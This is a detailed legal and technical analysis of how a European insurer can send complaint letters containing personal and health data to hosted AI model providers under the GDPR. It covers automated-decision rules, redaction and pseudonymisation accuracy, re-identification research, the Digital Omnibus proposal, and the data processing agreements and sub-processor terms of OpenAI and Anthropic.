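| Retention | How long it keeps letters, summaries and ratings, or how it decides |
| Rights | Access, correction, erasure, restriction, objection, withdrawal of any consent, and complaint to an authority; data portability where it applies |
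| Automated decisions | If Article 22 applies, the logic involved and the likely consequences |

A one-sentence request to leave out medical details unless the complaint depends on them would also reduce the amount of health data, with less effort than any filter.

Letters mention other people, such as a spouse, a physiotherapist or the driver of the other car. When a company obtains personal data from someone else, Article 14 normally requires it to inform the people concerned within a month, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The insurer can probably rely on this exception for people mentioned only in passing, but it must then protect their interests in other ways, including by publishing the information it would have given them.

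### Requests that reach prompts and answers

The policyholder can ask for a copy of her data under Article 15. The insurer has one month to answer, or three if the request is complex. It must look for her letter, the summary, the rating and any copy of the prompt in its logs. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice treated an examiner's comments on an exam script as the candidate's personal data, and a rating of her letter is similar. The insurer's notice may name only a category of recipients, but under *Österreichische Post* (2023) she is generally entitled to know which AI company received the letter if she asks.

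The provider's copies are harder to reach. A processor must help the controller answer requests, but the insurer should find out before the first request arrives whether the provider can locate one person's text. If the insurer's software records the identifier of each API request, both companies can search their records for it. A 30-day log may expire before the insurer's deadline to respond, but the insurer should not delay the search until the log is gone.

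Correction under Article 16 matters more than usual because models make mistakes. If the summary says the policyholder refused physiotherapy, when in fact the insurer refused to pay for it, she can have the summary corrected. An employee should edit it by hand, since rerunning the model may produce a different error.

Under Article 17, the insurer need not erase the letter while a claim is open or the law requires keeping it, but these reasons rarely justify keeping a copy in a query log. When the insurer corrects or erases data, it must tell every recipient, including the provider, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

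Because the insurer relies on legitimate interests, the policyholder can also object under Article 21 on grounds relating to her particular situation. The insurer must then stop processing her data unless it has compelling grounds that override her interests or needs the data for legal claims. It could contest her objection, but sending her letter to an employee instead of the model would be easier.

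People in a dispute with their insurer often want their data as evidence, and the present law allows this. In *FT v DW* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a patient was entitled to a free first copy of his dental records even though he wanted it to prepare a case against his dentist.

### When an urgency score becomes a decision

Article 22 protects people against decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. In its SCHUFA ruling (C-634/21) of December 2023, the Court of Justice rejected a defence similar to one the insurer might raise, that the model only produces a number and the insurer's employees answer the complaints.

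SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay a loan. A lender refused an applicant credit after receiving one of these scores. SCHUFA argued that it merely supplied a figure and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, applicants would often be unable to get an explanation of their score, because the lender often can't explain it and the agency, which could, would have no duty to.

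The insurer's staff clearly draw strongly on the rating, since it determines which letters they open first. It is less clear how seriously the rating affects policyholders. If an employee reads every complaint within two days, a low rating delays the complaint by a day or so, which is hardly comparable to losing a loan. If staff never get to the letters rated one, that rating amounts to a rejection. Between these extremes, the answer depends on how the delay affects people. A three-week wait may be a nuisance in a dispute about a cracked windscreen, but very serious for someone who has stopped treatment because she can't pay.

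The summary can cause the same problem less visibly. An employee who reads only the summary before clicking "reject" has made little of the decision herself. Human involvement has to be meaningful, which means that the employee must have the authority to disagree with the model and the information to do so. In practice, she has to read the letter itself to get that information.

An automated decision of this kind is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If it rests on a contract or consent, people can demand human intervention, put their case and contest the result. If the decision uses health data, the insurer needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. People can also ask for an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice required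 an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied, and said that a complex formula is not enough. This is hard to provide for a language model, because the insurer can disclose its instruction and describe how staff use the rating, but can't reliably explain why this letter got a two. The insurer is therefore much better off arranging the work so that Article 22 does not apply.

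### How far the Digital Omnibus has got

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed a regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus, that would amend the GDPR and several other laws. A companion law that delayed parts of the EU's AI Act has passed, but the GDPR changes have not, and progress on them has been difficult.

Parliament's committees on industry and civil liberties share the work, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. Their joint draft report of June 2026 largely preserved the GDPR's safeguards on individual rights and automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). It left some issues open because the political groups disagreed, according to *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital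 rights groups. EDRi also reported that Germany and Poland had led a minority that blocked a compromise among the member states at the end of June.

The member states agreed their position on 21 October. Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, but the Austrian privacy group noyb, in *AI* (2026), counts Germany among the supporters. Rudl expected Parliament to settle its own position in February 2027, which now looks optimistic. Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish business confederation, reported in *Digital Omnibus* on 7 December 2026 that Parliament's negotiations had paused after a split in its largest group, the centre-right EPP. The insurer should therefore plan for the current GDPR to apply in 2027.

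Some of the proposed changes would affect the duties described above. The Commission wants to replace the national lists of processing that does and does not need an impact assessment with EU-wide ones, according to the law firm Covington's blog Inside Privacy. It also wants to let companies refuse or charge for an access request from someone who abuses the right for purposes other than data protection, which could apply to the policyholder who is gathering evidence. The member states would also make it easier to refuse unfounded or excessive requests, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *Daten-Omnibus*. Their text also covers pseudonymised data and the reporting of breaches.

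### The clause on AI and legitimate interests

The most disputed change is a new article on AI, which the Commission numbered 88c and the member states renumbered 88bis. It would state expressly that a company may process personal data to develop or operate an AI system or model on the basis of legitimate interests. In the member states' version, safeguards and the right to object under Article 21 would apply to any AI processing, whatever its legal basis.

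Supporters of the clause want legal certainty. AI companies already rely on legitimate interests for training, but Cornelißen points out that whether they may do so has been contested. The clause would settle this. Companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people whose data they use, because that test is part of Article 6. The Irish minister Helen McEntee, whose government chaired the talks, said the whole package would maintain "high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights", The Brussels Times reported.

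Critics expect the balancing test to become a formality. noyb argues that companies would automatically have an overriding interest in anything they do "in the context of AI", including using old chats and data about people who were never their customers. It dismisses the added safeguards because Article 21 would apply anyway, and notes that Article 21 lets people opt out only in specific cases. The Commission's original proposal went further, with an unconditional right to object. EDRi warns more cautiously that a case-by-case test could turn into a broad permission.

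noyb overstates the effect of the wording, because a clause that leaves the balancing test in place does not make every use of AI lawful. But EDRi's worry is reasonable, because an authority will find it harder to rule against an interest that the legislature has singled out for approval. The clause also favours one technology, which is odd because a company that sorts letters with a language model would benefit, while one that uses a simple keyword list, with less risk to anyone, might not.

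The clause would do little for the insurer, because it would confirm that operating an AI system can be a legitimate interest, which is the step of the test the insurer already passes most easily. It might matter more to the provider, which could cite the clause if it wanted to use letters for its own development. But the clause would not release a processor from its contract, so the insurer could still forbid that use.

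The accompanying exception for health data would not solve the insurer's problem under Article 9 either. It covers sensitive data that remain in a dataset incidentally, and a company that finds such data must delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. The exception might suit a developer with a few stray diagnoses in a huge training set, but the insurer needs the summary to mention the back operation because the complaint is about it.

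## Removing or disguising personal data before it is sent

The model needs the details of the back operation to summarise the complaint, but not the patient's identity. To comply with data minimisation, the insurer can remove fields, replace names with placeholders, redact whatever a detector finds, or run the most sensitive step on its own machines. Protection increases roughly in that order, and a careful insurer would combine several methods.

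### Four methods and what they cost

The easiest method is to drop fields. A programmer can leave out the policy number, address and date of birth that people enter in separate boxes on the complaint form. This doesn't reduce the quality of the output if the model did not need those fields. The model may need dates, for example to work out that a policyholder has waited eleven weeks for her money, but the software can calculate the wait and send only that. Her letter still goes to the provider with her signature on it.

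Placeholders can hide some of the personal data in the letter. Software replaces the policyholder's name with "Person 1" wherever it finds it, stores the list linking the two on the insurer's computers, and restores the name when the summary comes back. Companies call this tokenisation, but it is unrelated to the way a model splits text into tokens. The model can still follow who did what to whom, so the summary should lose little.

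Names replaced with placeholders are not always restored correctly. In *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, Beskorovainyi (2026) had two small models write summaries and reply letters from synthetic documents. The software failed to restore one placeholder in 760 English answers. In Russian, where surnames change with grammatical case, about 5% of the name placeholders came back wrong. Dutch and French complaints would mostly avoid this problem. One model's English answers also contained 21 placeholders that the software had never issued. These figures do not measure the quality of the summaries.

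Redaction removes identifiers permanently, so there is no list of the originals for anyone to steal. A detector finds the identifiers, typically using rules for things like bank account numbers and a trained model for names and places. Software then blanks them out or replaces them with labels such as "name". The loss of quality can be small. Saha, Röhr and Bießmann (2026), in *Redakto*, trained three classifiers to predict whether a case before the European Court of Human Rights involved a violation. The classifiers scored 0.84 to 0.86 out of 1 on the original texts and 0.82 to 0.86 on redacted ones, and labels lowered the scores least. Redaction probably harms a summary more than a yes-or-no prediction, because a summary's reader wants to know who promised what.

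Detectors can also remove too much. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026) reports a precision of 0.25 to 0.27 for OpenAI's Privacy Filter in tests on legal and medical texts, so only about a quarter of what the filter flagged was correct. If the insurer sets its detector to remove every mention of illness, the detector may also remove the reason the complaint is urgent.

The safest method is to process sensitive data on the company's own computers. *Estimating Functional Independence Measure Scores From Japanese Rehabilitation Notes* describes a hospital in Japan that used a model on its own computer to estimate how independently patients could function. The model read unredacted notes, but the hospital didn't send them to any outside server.

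This method requires hardware and usually means using a weaker model. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* (Kuo, Soltan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well several models redacted British hospital records. Llama 3 8B, which is small enough for an ordinary workstation, found 99% of the identifiers, but about 92% of what it removed was not identifying, including some diagnoses and symptoms. Another small model, Gemma 7B, invented medical history. Both models date from 2024, and small models have improved since. The two models in Beskorovainyi's test ran on a single Apple computer with 24 GB of memory. The insurer could try such a model on the letters that its filter flags for health data, and send the complaints about late payments to the provider.

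### How many identifiers the detectors miss

Placeholders and redaction both depend on finding the identifiers. Researchers measure this as recall, the share of identifiers found. The best tool that Kuo and colleagues tested on 3,650 real hospital records, Microsoft's Azure de-identification service, had a recall of 95.0%, compared with 98.6% for clinicians doing the same job by hand. The best model that Saha and colleagues trained had a recall of 93.7% on German emails, which are closer to complaint letters than hospital records are.

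Averages like these hide large differences between tools and between types of data. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compared four tools on documents containing US Social Security numbers. Presidio, a free tool originally developed at Microsoft, flagged 97% of these documents, Google's tool 93%, Amazon's 77% and Microsoft's Azure language service 70%. *De-identification of child protection intake reports using relationship-based replacement (DI-REBAR)* reports that its software found at least 92% of names in child protection reports but only about 60% of hospitals, which an injured policyholder may well mention.

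The most sensitive personal details can be the hardest to detect. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages. Presidio found only 7% of the most sensitive details, which include health data, criminal offences and dates of birth. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77%, but a company that uses a hosted model as its detector must send the unredacted data to a provider first.

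Suppose the insurer's tool finds 97% of identifiers, which is optimistic for free text, and each complaint contains six. The month's 40,000 complaints then contain 240,000 identifiers, and the tool misses 7,200 of them. If misses are independent, the tool finds all six identifiers in about 83% of complaints (0.97 to the sixth power). The other 17%, almost 6,700 complaints a month, still contain at least one identifier.

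| Recall | Identifiers left per month | Complaints with at least one left |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 12,000 | 26.5% (about 10,600) |
| 97% | 7,200 | 16.7% (about 6,700) |
| 99% | 2,400 | 5.9% (about 2,300) |

The misses are not independent. In Beskorovainyi's test of 1,000 synthetic British documents, the existing tool with the fewest leaks left at least one identifier fully visible in 38% of the clean documents, but in 86% of those with typos and unusual number formats. Each document had about 26 identifiers, many more than a complaint has. If misses cluster like this, fewer than 6,700 complaints are affected, but each reveals more, and the people exposed are those who write in a hurry or spell badly.

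Unlike a general-purpose tool, the insurer's software can search each letter for the policyholder's name, address and policy number before the detector starts, because the insurer already knows them. Beskorovainyi's own program uses a related method. Once it finds a name, it masks that name everywhere. It left an identifier fully visible in only 0.2% of the British documents, but it would probably do worse on other documents, because Beskorovainyi developed it on documents from the same generator.

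### Recognising people from what is left

Even after every name and other direct identifier is removed, the events a text describes can identify a person. For example, if a fire in a village bakery made the local news, a complaint about the fire identifies the baker without naming anyone.

Language models have made such clues much easier to follow. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) built 822 synthetic interviews from public facts about real people, removed the names, and told models with web search to identify the speakers. The best models named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. Without searching, three models identified 15% to 28% of the speakers using only what they had learned in training.

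Wen and Li then used Presidio to mask the remaining named entities in 143 interviews that at least one model had already solved. This changed 0.42% of the characters. Average accuracy across 12 model set-ups fell only from 75.1% to 62.0%, and at least one still solved 85.3% of the interviews. The models used ordinary phrases that a detector would not normally flag, such as a job combined with a project and a period of years. Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, cutting accuracy to 34.2%, but this would not suit an insurer that needs an accurate summary of a claim.

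These figures overstate the danger to a typical policyholder, because everyone in the test had described themselves publicly online. Results on real interviews were lower. When Wen and Li examined 1,250 interviews that Anthropic had published without names, they found 43 matches that remained after checking, or 3.4%. Earlier attacks on selected scientists in the same collection identified a larger share. Li identified 6 of 24 in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), and Lermen, Paleka and colleagues identified 9 of 33 in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026).

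The most reassuring evidence comes from d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised*. They tried to identify people from a sample of the searches that EU law requires Google to share with competitors. They identified 0.094% of the 98,501 people they targeted, and Google confirmed the matches. But each match cost only about €105, which would not deter anyone with a reason to look. The dataset also split users' histories into sessions of three searches, whereas a complaint letter contains one person's whole story. The risk for complaints probably falls between those found for searches and interviews, and is highest for policyholders with unusual jobs or accidents reported in newspapers.

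### Whether disguised letters are personal data for the provider

A provider that receives only placeholders might argue that the letters are not personal data in its hands, since it has no key. If that were right, the GDPR would not apply to what it does with them.

The Court of Justice considered a similar argument in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular about possible compensation. It replaced their names with random codes that only it could link back to them (datenschutz notizen, *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement*). It then passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) upheld their complaints,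 but the EU's General Court annulled that decision.

In September 2025 the Court of Justice set that judgment aside and sent the case back. According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), a press release on the ruling, personal opinions necessarily relate to the people who express them. The court also held that pseudonymised data are not personal data for everyone in every case, because the codes may effectively prevent a recipient from identifying anyone. But the duty to inform people about the recipients of their data depends on what the controller knows at the time of collection. The SRB knew who had written the comments, so it had to tell those people about Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

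The ruling on pseudonymised data is of limited help to a model provider that acts as a processor. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), whether a processor's data are personal is assessed from the controller's perspective. If a retailer sends customer records to an agency for analysis and can identify the customers, the records are personal data for the agency too. By the same reasoning, the insurer's disguised letters remain personal data for a provider acting as its processor, and the insurer and provider still need a data processing agreement.

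The EDPB cites no judgment for this rule and bases it on the GDPR's aim of stopping controllers from escaping their duties by outsourcing. The guidelines are also a draft, open for consultation until 30 October 2026 according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). A provider could therefore contest the rule, but an insurer that went without a contract on that basis would be taking a large risk.

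If a provider is a separate controller, as it may be for some misuse monitoring, whether the data are anonymous for it is judged from its own perspective. They are anonymous only if the likelihood that it could identify someone, using means reasonably likely to be used, is insignificant. This is hard to show for free text. The EDPB says such means can be as simple as a web search, and AI agents will probably make them easier to use. A contractual promise not to identify anyone does not count as a legal prohibition and can only supplement technical measures. The EDPB also warns against relying on a recipient's lack of motivation, since identification can happen by accident. A model provider would be in a particularly weak position to argue that the data are anonymous, because it sells the kind of tool that Wen and Li used.

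Under the guidelines, a dataset that mixes personal and anonymous data counts as personal data unless the holder treats the two parts separately. The insurer cannot separate them, because it doesn't know which 6,700 letters contain identifiers that its detector missed. Other people named in the letters, such as the policyholder's physiotherapist, need protection too. The argument that the data is anonymous is much stronger for a short structured record, such as "physiotherapy claim, refused, waiting 11 weeks", which could describe many people.

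The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would strengthen the provider's argument. Under its amended definition, information would not be personal data for a company that cannot itself identify the person, even if a later recipient could. The Commission presented this as a clarification based on case law, but the EDPB and the EDPS thought it went beyond the case law and narrowed the definition, and they urged legislators to reject it. The part about later recipients also conflicts with the EDPB's reading of *EDPS v SRB*, under which data can become personal for a company that is likely to pass them to someone able to identify people. The member states decided in October to keep the present definition, so the change now looks unlikely.

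The insurer still has duties whether or not that argument succeeds, because it holds both the original letters and the key. The EDPB's guidelines on pseudonymisation, adopted in January 2025, treat pseudonymised data as personal data, according to SCL's *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities* (2025). The guidelines predate *EDPS v SRB* and may be too broad when applied to some recipients, but they are clearly right about the company that holds the key. The EDPB (2025) still describes pseudonymisation as a safeguard that can help a company meet its obligations.

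The insurer therefore still needs a legal basis, and an exception that permits it to process health data, both for disguising the letters and for sending them. After *EDPS v SRB*, it must also tell policyholders about the AI provider, even if the provider sees only placeholders such as "Person 1" instead of names. The EDPB warns companies not to call data "anonymous" or "de-identified" while people are still identifiable. The insurer's privacy notice could accurately say instead that it removes names and policy numbers where it can find them.

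## Checking the contract with the provider

The insurer can send the letters to the provider only under a data processing agreement, even if the letters are disguised. Article 28(3) of the GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), sets out what that agreement must contain. The agreement must be in writing, but an electronic document is enough. A customer accepts OpenAI's agreement by clicking "I agree", by accepting an order form or simply by using the services, so the insurer may have agreed to terms that nobody in the company has read.

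### The eight commitments in Article 28(3)

The agreement must first set out the subject matter, duration, nature and purpose of the processing, the types of personal data, the people they concern, and the controller's rights and obligations. It must then commit the processor to eight duties. The table compares these with OpenAI's agreement, in force since 1 January 2026, and Anthropic's current one.

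| Article 28(3) | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Follow documented instructions unless EU or national law requires otherwise | Yes, unless "applicable law" requires otherwise; informs the customer first if it legally can | Yes, with the same exception; no promise in this clause to inform the customer first |
| (b) Bind staff to confidentiality | Yes | Yes |
| (c) Take the security measures that Article 32 requires | "Reasonable and appropriate" measures, set out in the main services agreement | Measures listed in a schedule |
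| (d) Respect the rules on sub-processors | General authorisation, 30 days to object | General authorisation, 15 days to object |
| (e) Help with people's requests | Informs the customer of requests and maintains measures that help it respond | Forwards requests promptly and gives "reasonable and timely" help |
| (f) Help with security, breaches and impact assessments | Reasonable assistance | Reasonable assistance |
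| (g) Delete or return data at the end | On the customer's instruction, with no deadline | Within 30 days, except for legal duties, disputes and combating harmful use |
| (h) Provide information and allow audits | One audit a year at the customer's expense; a report summary may replace it | One audit a year at the customer's expense, with exceptions |

Both agreements cover nearly the whole list. Microsoft, which also sells OpenAI's models through its cloud, follows the GDPR's structure more closely. An earlier edition of its agreement includes an attachment with terms on GDPR Articles 5, 28, 32 and 33. But a contract can cover every item on the list and still be weakly worded.

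Both AI companies may depart from instructions when "applicable law" requires it, which could include an American court order. The GDPR mentions only EU and member state law. The EDPB's *Opinion 22/2024 on certain obligations following from the reliance on processor(s)* (2024) concludes that similar wording doesn't infringe Article 28 by itself, but is very unlikely to be enough on its own for data processed outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). A provider also can't treat the clause as an instruction from the customer.

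The EDPB does require the provider to promise to inform the controller before any such processing. OpenAI promises this, but Anthropic promises only to report when it can no longer meet its obligations. Where the EU's standard clauses for transfers apply, they largely make up for this omission.

The customer's instructions also matter for the dispute about misuse monitoring. In February 2024, OpenAI's data processing agreement listed "platform abuse, trust and safety monitoring" among the purposes of processing. The current version omits this, but it treats the whole services agreement, including its clause on preventing abuse, as the customer's instructions. A lawyer who reads only the data processing agreement would miss that clause.

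OpenAI has also moved its security measures, which were in an exhibit to the 2024 agreement. The current agreement refers to the services agreement instead. Anthropic's schedule is more specific and includes encryption of stored data, multi-factor authentication and yearly penetration tests, in which outside specialists try to break in. Anthropic also gives its data processing agreement priority over the main contract if they conflict. OpenAI's 2024 agreement had the same rule, but the current one doesn't, so the insurer should look for an order of priority in the services agreement.

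### Audits

Article 28 entitles the controller to all the information it needs to demonstrate compliance, and to audits and inspections. OpenAI allows one audit a year. The audit must be necessary and cause minimal disruption, and the customer must pay the full cost. Where the law permits, OpenAI may provide a summary of its own audit reports instead.

For routine checks, the summary may be enough. The EDPB accepts questionnaires, certifications and reports from trustworthy third parties as ways to check a processor. A Belgian insurer's staff would probably learn little from walking around a data centre, and a more useful step would be to ask the provider how many of the insurer's letters were flagged last year and who opened them.

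The annual limit is harder to defend. The GDPR contains no such limit, and a customer that completed its audit in March would have good reason for another if intruders got into the provider's systems in April. Anthropic allows a second audit within twelve months if there are signs of non-compliance or an authority requires one. It also covers its own costs when the audit follows a security breach or the law requires it. The insurer should ask OpenAI for the same exceptions.

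### What the customer takes on

OpenAI's customer takes responsibility for settings such as retention periods and guarantees that it has given all necessary notices and has the necessary rights and consents. So if the insurer sends OpenAI a complaint about an illness and no exception under Article 9 of the GDPR applies, it breaches both the contract and the GDPR.

Some important terms are outside the agreement. The 30-day retention for Anthropic's most capable models, for example, comes from the help page *Covered Models*, which the company updates when it designates new models. An engineer might switch to one of these models by changing one line of code, and that could change how long an outside company keeps the complaints. The insurer's privacy staff should approve a change of model, as they would a change of contract.

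### The health data missing from the schedules

OpenAI's description of the data lists names, contact details, demographic information and anything else that users put in free text. Under sensitive data, it states that none is intended to be transferred "unless the user includes it unexpectedly in unstructured data". That exception doesn't fit the insurer, which knows that some of its 40,000 letters a month will mention illness. Anthropic's entry for special categories of data is "None".

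Neither data processing agreement expressly bans health data, but Article 28 requires the contract to set out the types of personal data, and the insurer would be relying on a description it knows to be wrong. Under Anthropic's agreement, the customer also agrees that the listed security measures are appropriate to the risks of the processing described in the contract, which doesn't mention health data. If the letters leaked, the insurer would struggle to show that the two companies had considered details such as back operations and depression when they chose those measures.

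The best solution is a one-page annex, signed by both companies, that describes complaint letters containing health data and any extra safeguards. An email from the insurer might not be enough, because OpenAI's definition of the customer's instructions covers the contract and the tools within the service but does not mention other messages.

If the provider won't sign the annex, the insurer can hold back the letters that its filter flags for health data. Any that the filter misses would then be unexpected, which fits OpenAI's wording but not Anthropic's. Letters containing health data that the insurer sends deliberately, with the policyholder's explicit consent, would still need the annex.

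### Sub-processors and the right to object

OpenAI (2026) lists 19 outside companies as sub-processors, 17 of which may handle data from its API. Most provide computing, storage or customer support, and the support companies receive only what a customer chooses to share with them. Moderation is more sensitive because OpenAI may share samples of content flagged by its systems with TaskUs in the Philippines or Accenture in the United States, Canada and the Philippines. A contractor on another continent might then read a flagged complaint. A third company, Cinder, supplies a platform for moderation. Zero data retention removes Cinder and two data-handling companies, Snowflake and Confluent, from the list for API customers.

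Article 28 lets a controller authorise sub-processors in two ways. With specific authorisation, the controller approves each sub-processor, and the EDPB treats silence as a refusal. With general authorisation, which OpenAI and Anthropic both use, the processor announces a new sub-processor and the controller has to object in time.

An OpenAI customer can object within 30 days of the notice. OpenAI must then try to address the concern or offer a reasonable alternative. If it finds no commercially feasible solution, or the dispute remains unresolved 30 days after it receives the objection, either side may terminate the services that depend on the new company, and OpenAI refunds any prepaid fees for the remaining period. The customer therefore cannot veto the new company. If OpenAI announces a new moderator on 1 March and the insurer objects on 31 March, the insurer may have to choose by the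 end of April between accepting the moderator and moving 40,000 letters a month to another model.

The notice itself is another weak point. OpenAI may give it in a blog post, although customers can subscribe to emails. The EDPB expects a processor to actively tell the controller about changes, and a blog post the insurer has to find hardly does that. Under the 2024 agreement, email subscribers were entitled to at least 15 days' notice before a change took effect. The current agreement gives customers longer to object but doesn't clearly require OpenAI to wait until that period ends before making the change. OpenAI may well intend to wait, since the 30 days count as prior notice under the agreement's terms for British transfers, but the insurer should get this confirmed.

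Anthropic promises notice before a new sub-processor gets access. The customer then has 15 days to object on reasonable privacy or security grounds, and is treated as consenting if it doesn't. If it objects, the two companies must look for a solution in good faith, but the clause contains no right to terminate if they fail to find one.

In May 2026, Microsoft cut its notice period for new AI sub-processors from six months to 30 days, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft's DPA update cuts AI subprocessor notice to 30 days* (2026). A customer can test another supplier properly in six months, but probably not in 30 days. Microsoft (2026) published a further edition of the agreement in November, so a customer should check the notice period in that edition.

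Article 28(4) of the GDPR makes a processor "fully liable" to the controller for a sub-processor's failures, but OpenAI and Anthropic accept this liability only within the limits in their main agreements. If the controller is an insurer, these limits can't reduce what a policyholder may claim from it, but they might prevent it from recovering the full amount from the provider.

### How far down the chain to check

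Sub-processors can have sub-processors of their own. The Danish data protection authority asked the EDPB whether a controller has to identify all of them and how thoroughly it has to check them, and the EDPB answered in Opinion 22/2024.

Even when the risk is low, the controller must always have available the name, address and contact person of every company in the chain, and a description of what each company does. It needs these details to respond quickly to a breach or to tell a policyholder which companies received her letter. The EDPB expects the processor to supply the details and keep them up to date. OpenAI's list gives each outside company's name, purpose and places of processing, but no street address or contact person. It also doesn't cover companies further down the chain, so the insurer has to request that information as well as the missing contact details.

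The controller must also verify that each company offers sufficient guarantees of protection. The insurer can start with the information its provider supplies, and ask for more if that is incomplete or looks wrong. It should check more thoroughly when the processing is high-risk, as processing health complaints probably is.

The insurer doesn't have to collect every contract between its provider and the sub-processors. The EDPB recommends checking samples, and asking for a particular contract if there is reason for doubt, such as a breach at that sub-processor. The sub-processors' obligations must be the same in substance as those in the main agreement, but the wording can differ. So OpenAI's promise to impose "comparable" obligations may be acceptable, depending on what the contracts contain. Checking the contracts doesn't prove that the sub-processors comply with them.

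The law firm HSF Kramer writes in *EDPB Opinion How far down the supply chain do controller duties extend* that the opinion appears to place significant extra burdens on controllers. That criticism is fair for the contact details, which few customers will ever use for most companies on the list. The checks on guarantees are more reasonable, because the insurer can concentrate on the companies whose staff might read a letter. For OpenAI, the insurer would start with TaskUs and Accenture.

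### The Commission's contract for Microsoft 365

An imprecise contract can put the customer in breach of data protection law. The European Commission, for example, uses Microsoft 365 under a 2021 licensing agreement for the EU institutions. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) opened an investigation in May 2021 and decided in March 2024 that the Commission had broken the law. The EDPS applied Article 29(3) of the institutions' separate regulation, which corresponds to Article 28(3) of the GDPR.

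The EDPS summarizes the decision in *European Commission's use of Microsoft 365 infringes data protection law* (2024). The agreement did not sufficiently specify which types of personal data Microsoft could collect for which purposes, and the Commission had not given clear enough documented instructions. The agreement also did not specify which data could go to which recipients in which countries. It did not ensure that only EU or national law could stop Microsoft from telling the Commission about a request to disclose data processed in Europe.

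The EDPS reprimanded the Commission and gave it until 9 December 2024 to fix the problems. It also ordered the Commission to suspend data flows to Microsoft and its sub-processors in countries without an adequacy decision, which is the Commission's finding that a country protects personal data well enough. The Commission and Microsoft challenged the EDPS's decision in court, according to Digital Watch's *EU reviews Microsoft 365 data compliance*.

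More than a year of work followed. Wiewiórowski (2025), in *Closure of enforcement proceedings in the Commission's use of Microsoft 365*, accepted in July 2025 that the Commission had remedied the infringements. Wiewiórowski, who headed the EDPS, listed these contractual changes among the reasons:

- The Commission specified the types of data and the purposes, with measures to keep this accurate if Microsoft changes the service.
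- It brought all the Microsoft 365 services it receives under the stricter data protection terms.
- It gave binding instructions to Microsoft, its affiliates and its sub-processors, and named the permitted recipients and countries.
- It added terms on disclosure requests and on notifying the Commission about them.

Technical changes also helped, including Microsoft's work to keep more data and staff in Europe. The Commission has offered the improved terms to other EU institutions. The EDPS's *European Commission brings use of Microsoft 365 into compliance* (2025) cautions that the closure covers only the provisions the EDPS examined.

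The insurer's position is simpler, because its software sends one kind of document for one purpose. But OpenAI's description of the data ends by including any other information that users provide, which makes it open-ended in much the same way as the Commission's contract was. The EDPS took action against the Commission, the customer, even though Microsoft ran the service. A data protection authority could do the same to an insurer.

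### Customers with no bargaining power

The European Commission could get Microsoft to amend its terms. A medium-sized insurer may get only a link to the standard agreement, and a dental practice certainly will. Both are still fully responsible for complying with the GDPR, even if they can't negotiate the terms.

This rule is defensible because, if customers with little bargaining power were exempt, a large provider could remove protection from their patients and policyholders just by refusing to negotiate. Most of the commitments in the table would also satisfy Article 28 for an ordinary complaint. The customer still decides what to send, which settings to use and whether to buy the service.

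The customer cannot fix some gaps alone. It cannot add health data to a schedule without the provider's agreement, get a sub-processor's contact details from a provider that doesn't reply, or remove Anthropic's exception for keeping data to combat harmful use. Switching providers helps little if the next one's terms have similar gaps. The rule would work better if authorities also put pressure on the few companies that write these agreements, instead of leaving thousands of customers to ask for the same changes.

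The Commission has published standard clauses for contracts between controllers and processors, separate from its clauses for transfers. They entitle the controller to request copies of the sub-processors' contracts, with business secrets removed. A small customer could propose these clauses instead of drafting its own, but the provider has to agree. Asking is worthwhile even if the provider refuses, because a written refusal shows an authority that the customer noticed the problem.

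Under the standard terms, the insurer can reasonably send complaints about late payments once it has chosen its settings, subscribed to notices about sub-processors and recorded its checks. It should hold back letters it knows contain health data until the provider signs an annex that covers them.

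## Establishing whether the provider trains on what it is sent

One setting the insurer has to check determines whether the provider may train future models on the complaints the insurer sends. Paid business products normally don't allow this by default, but there are exceptions, and an employee can trigger some of them with one click.

### What the providers' terms allow

OpenAI has not trained on data sent to its API since 1 March 2023, unless the customer explicitly opts in. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on what people type into consumer ChatGPT accounts unless they opt out, and opting out applies only to new conversations.

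Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users of the Free, Pro and Max plans until 8 October 2025 to choose whether the company could train on their chats. Anthropic keeps chats for five years if the user agrees and for 30 days if the user refuses. The choice covers new chats and any old ones that the user resumes. If an employee who agreed resumes a chat from 2024 in which he pasted a complaint letter, Anthropic may train on the letter. Consumers kept this choice when the privacy policy changed again in July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

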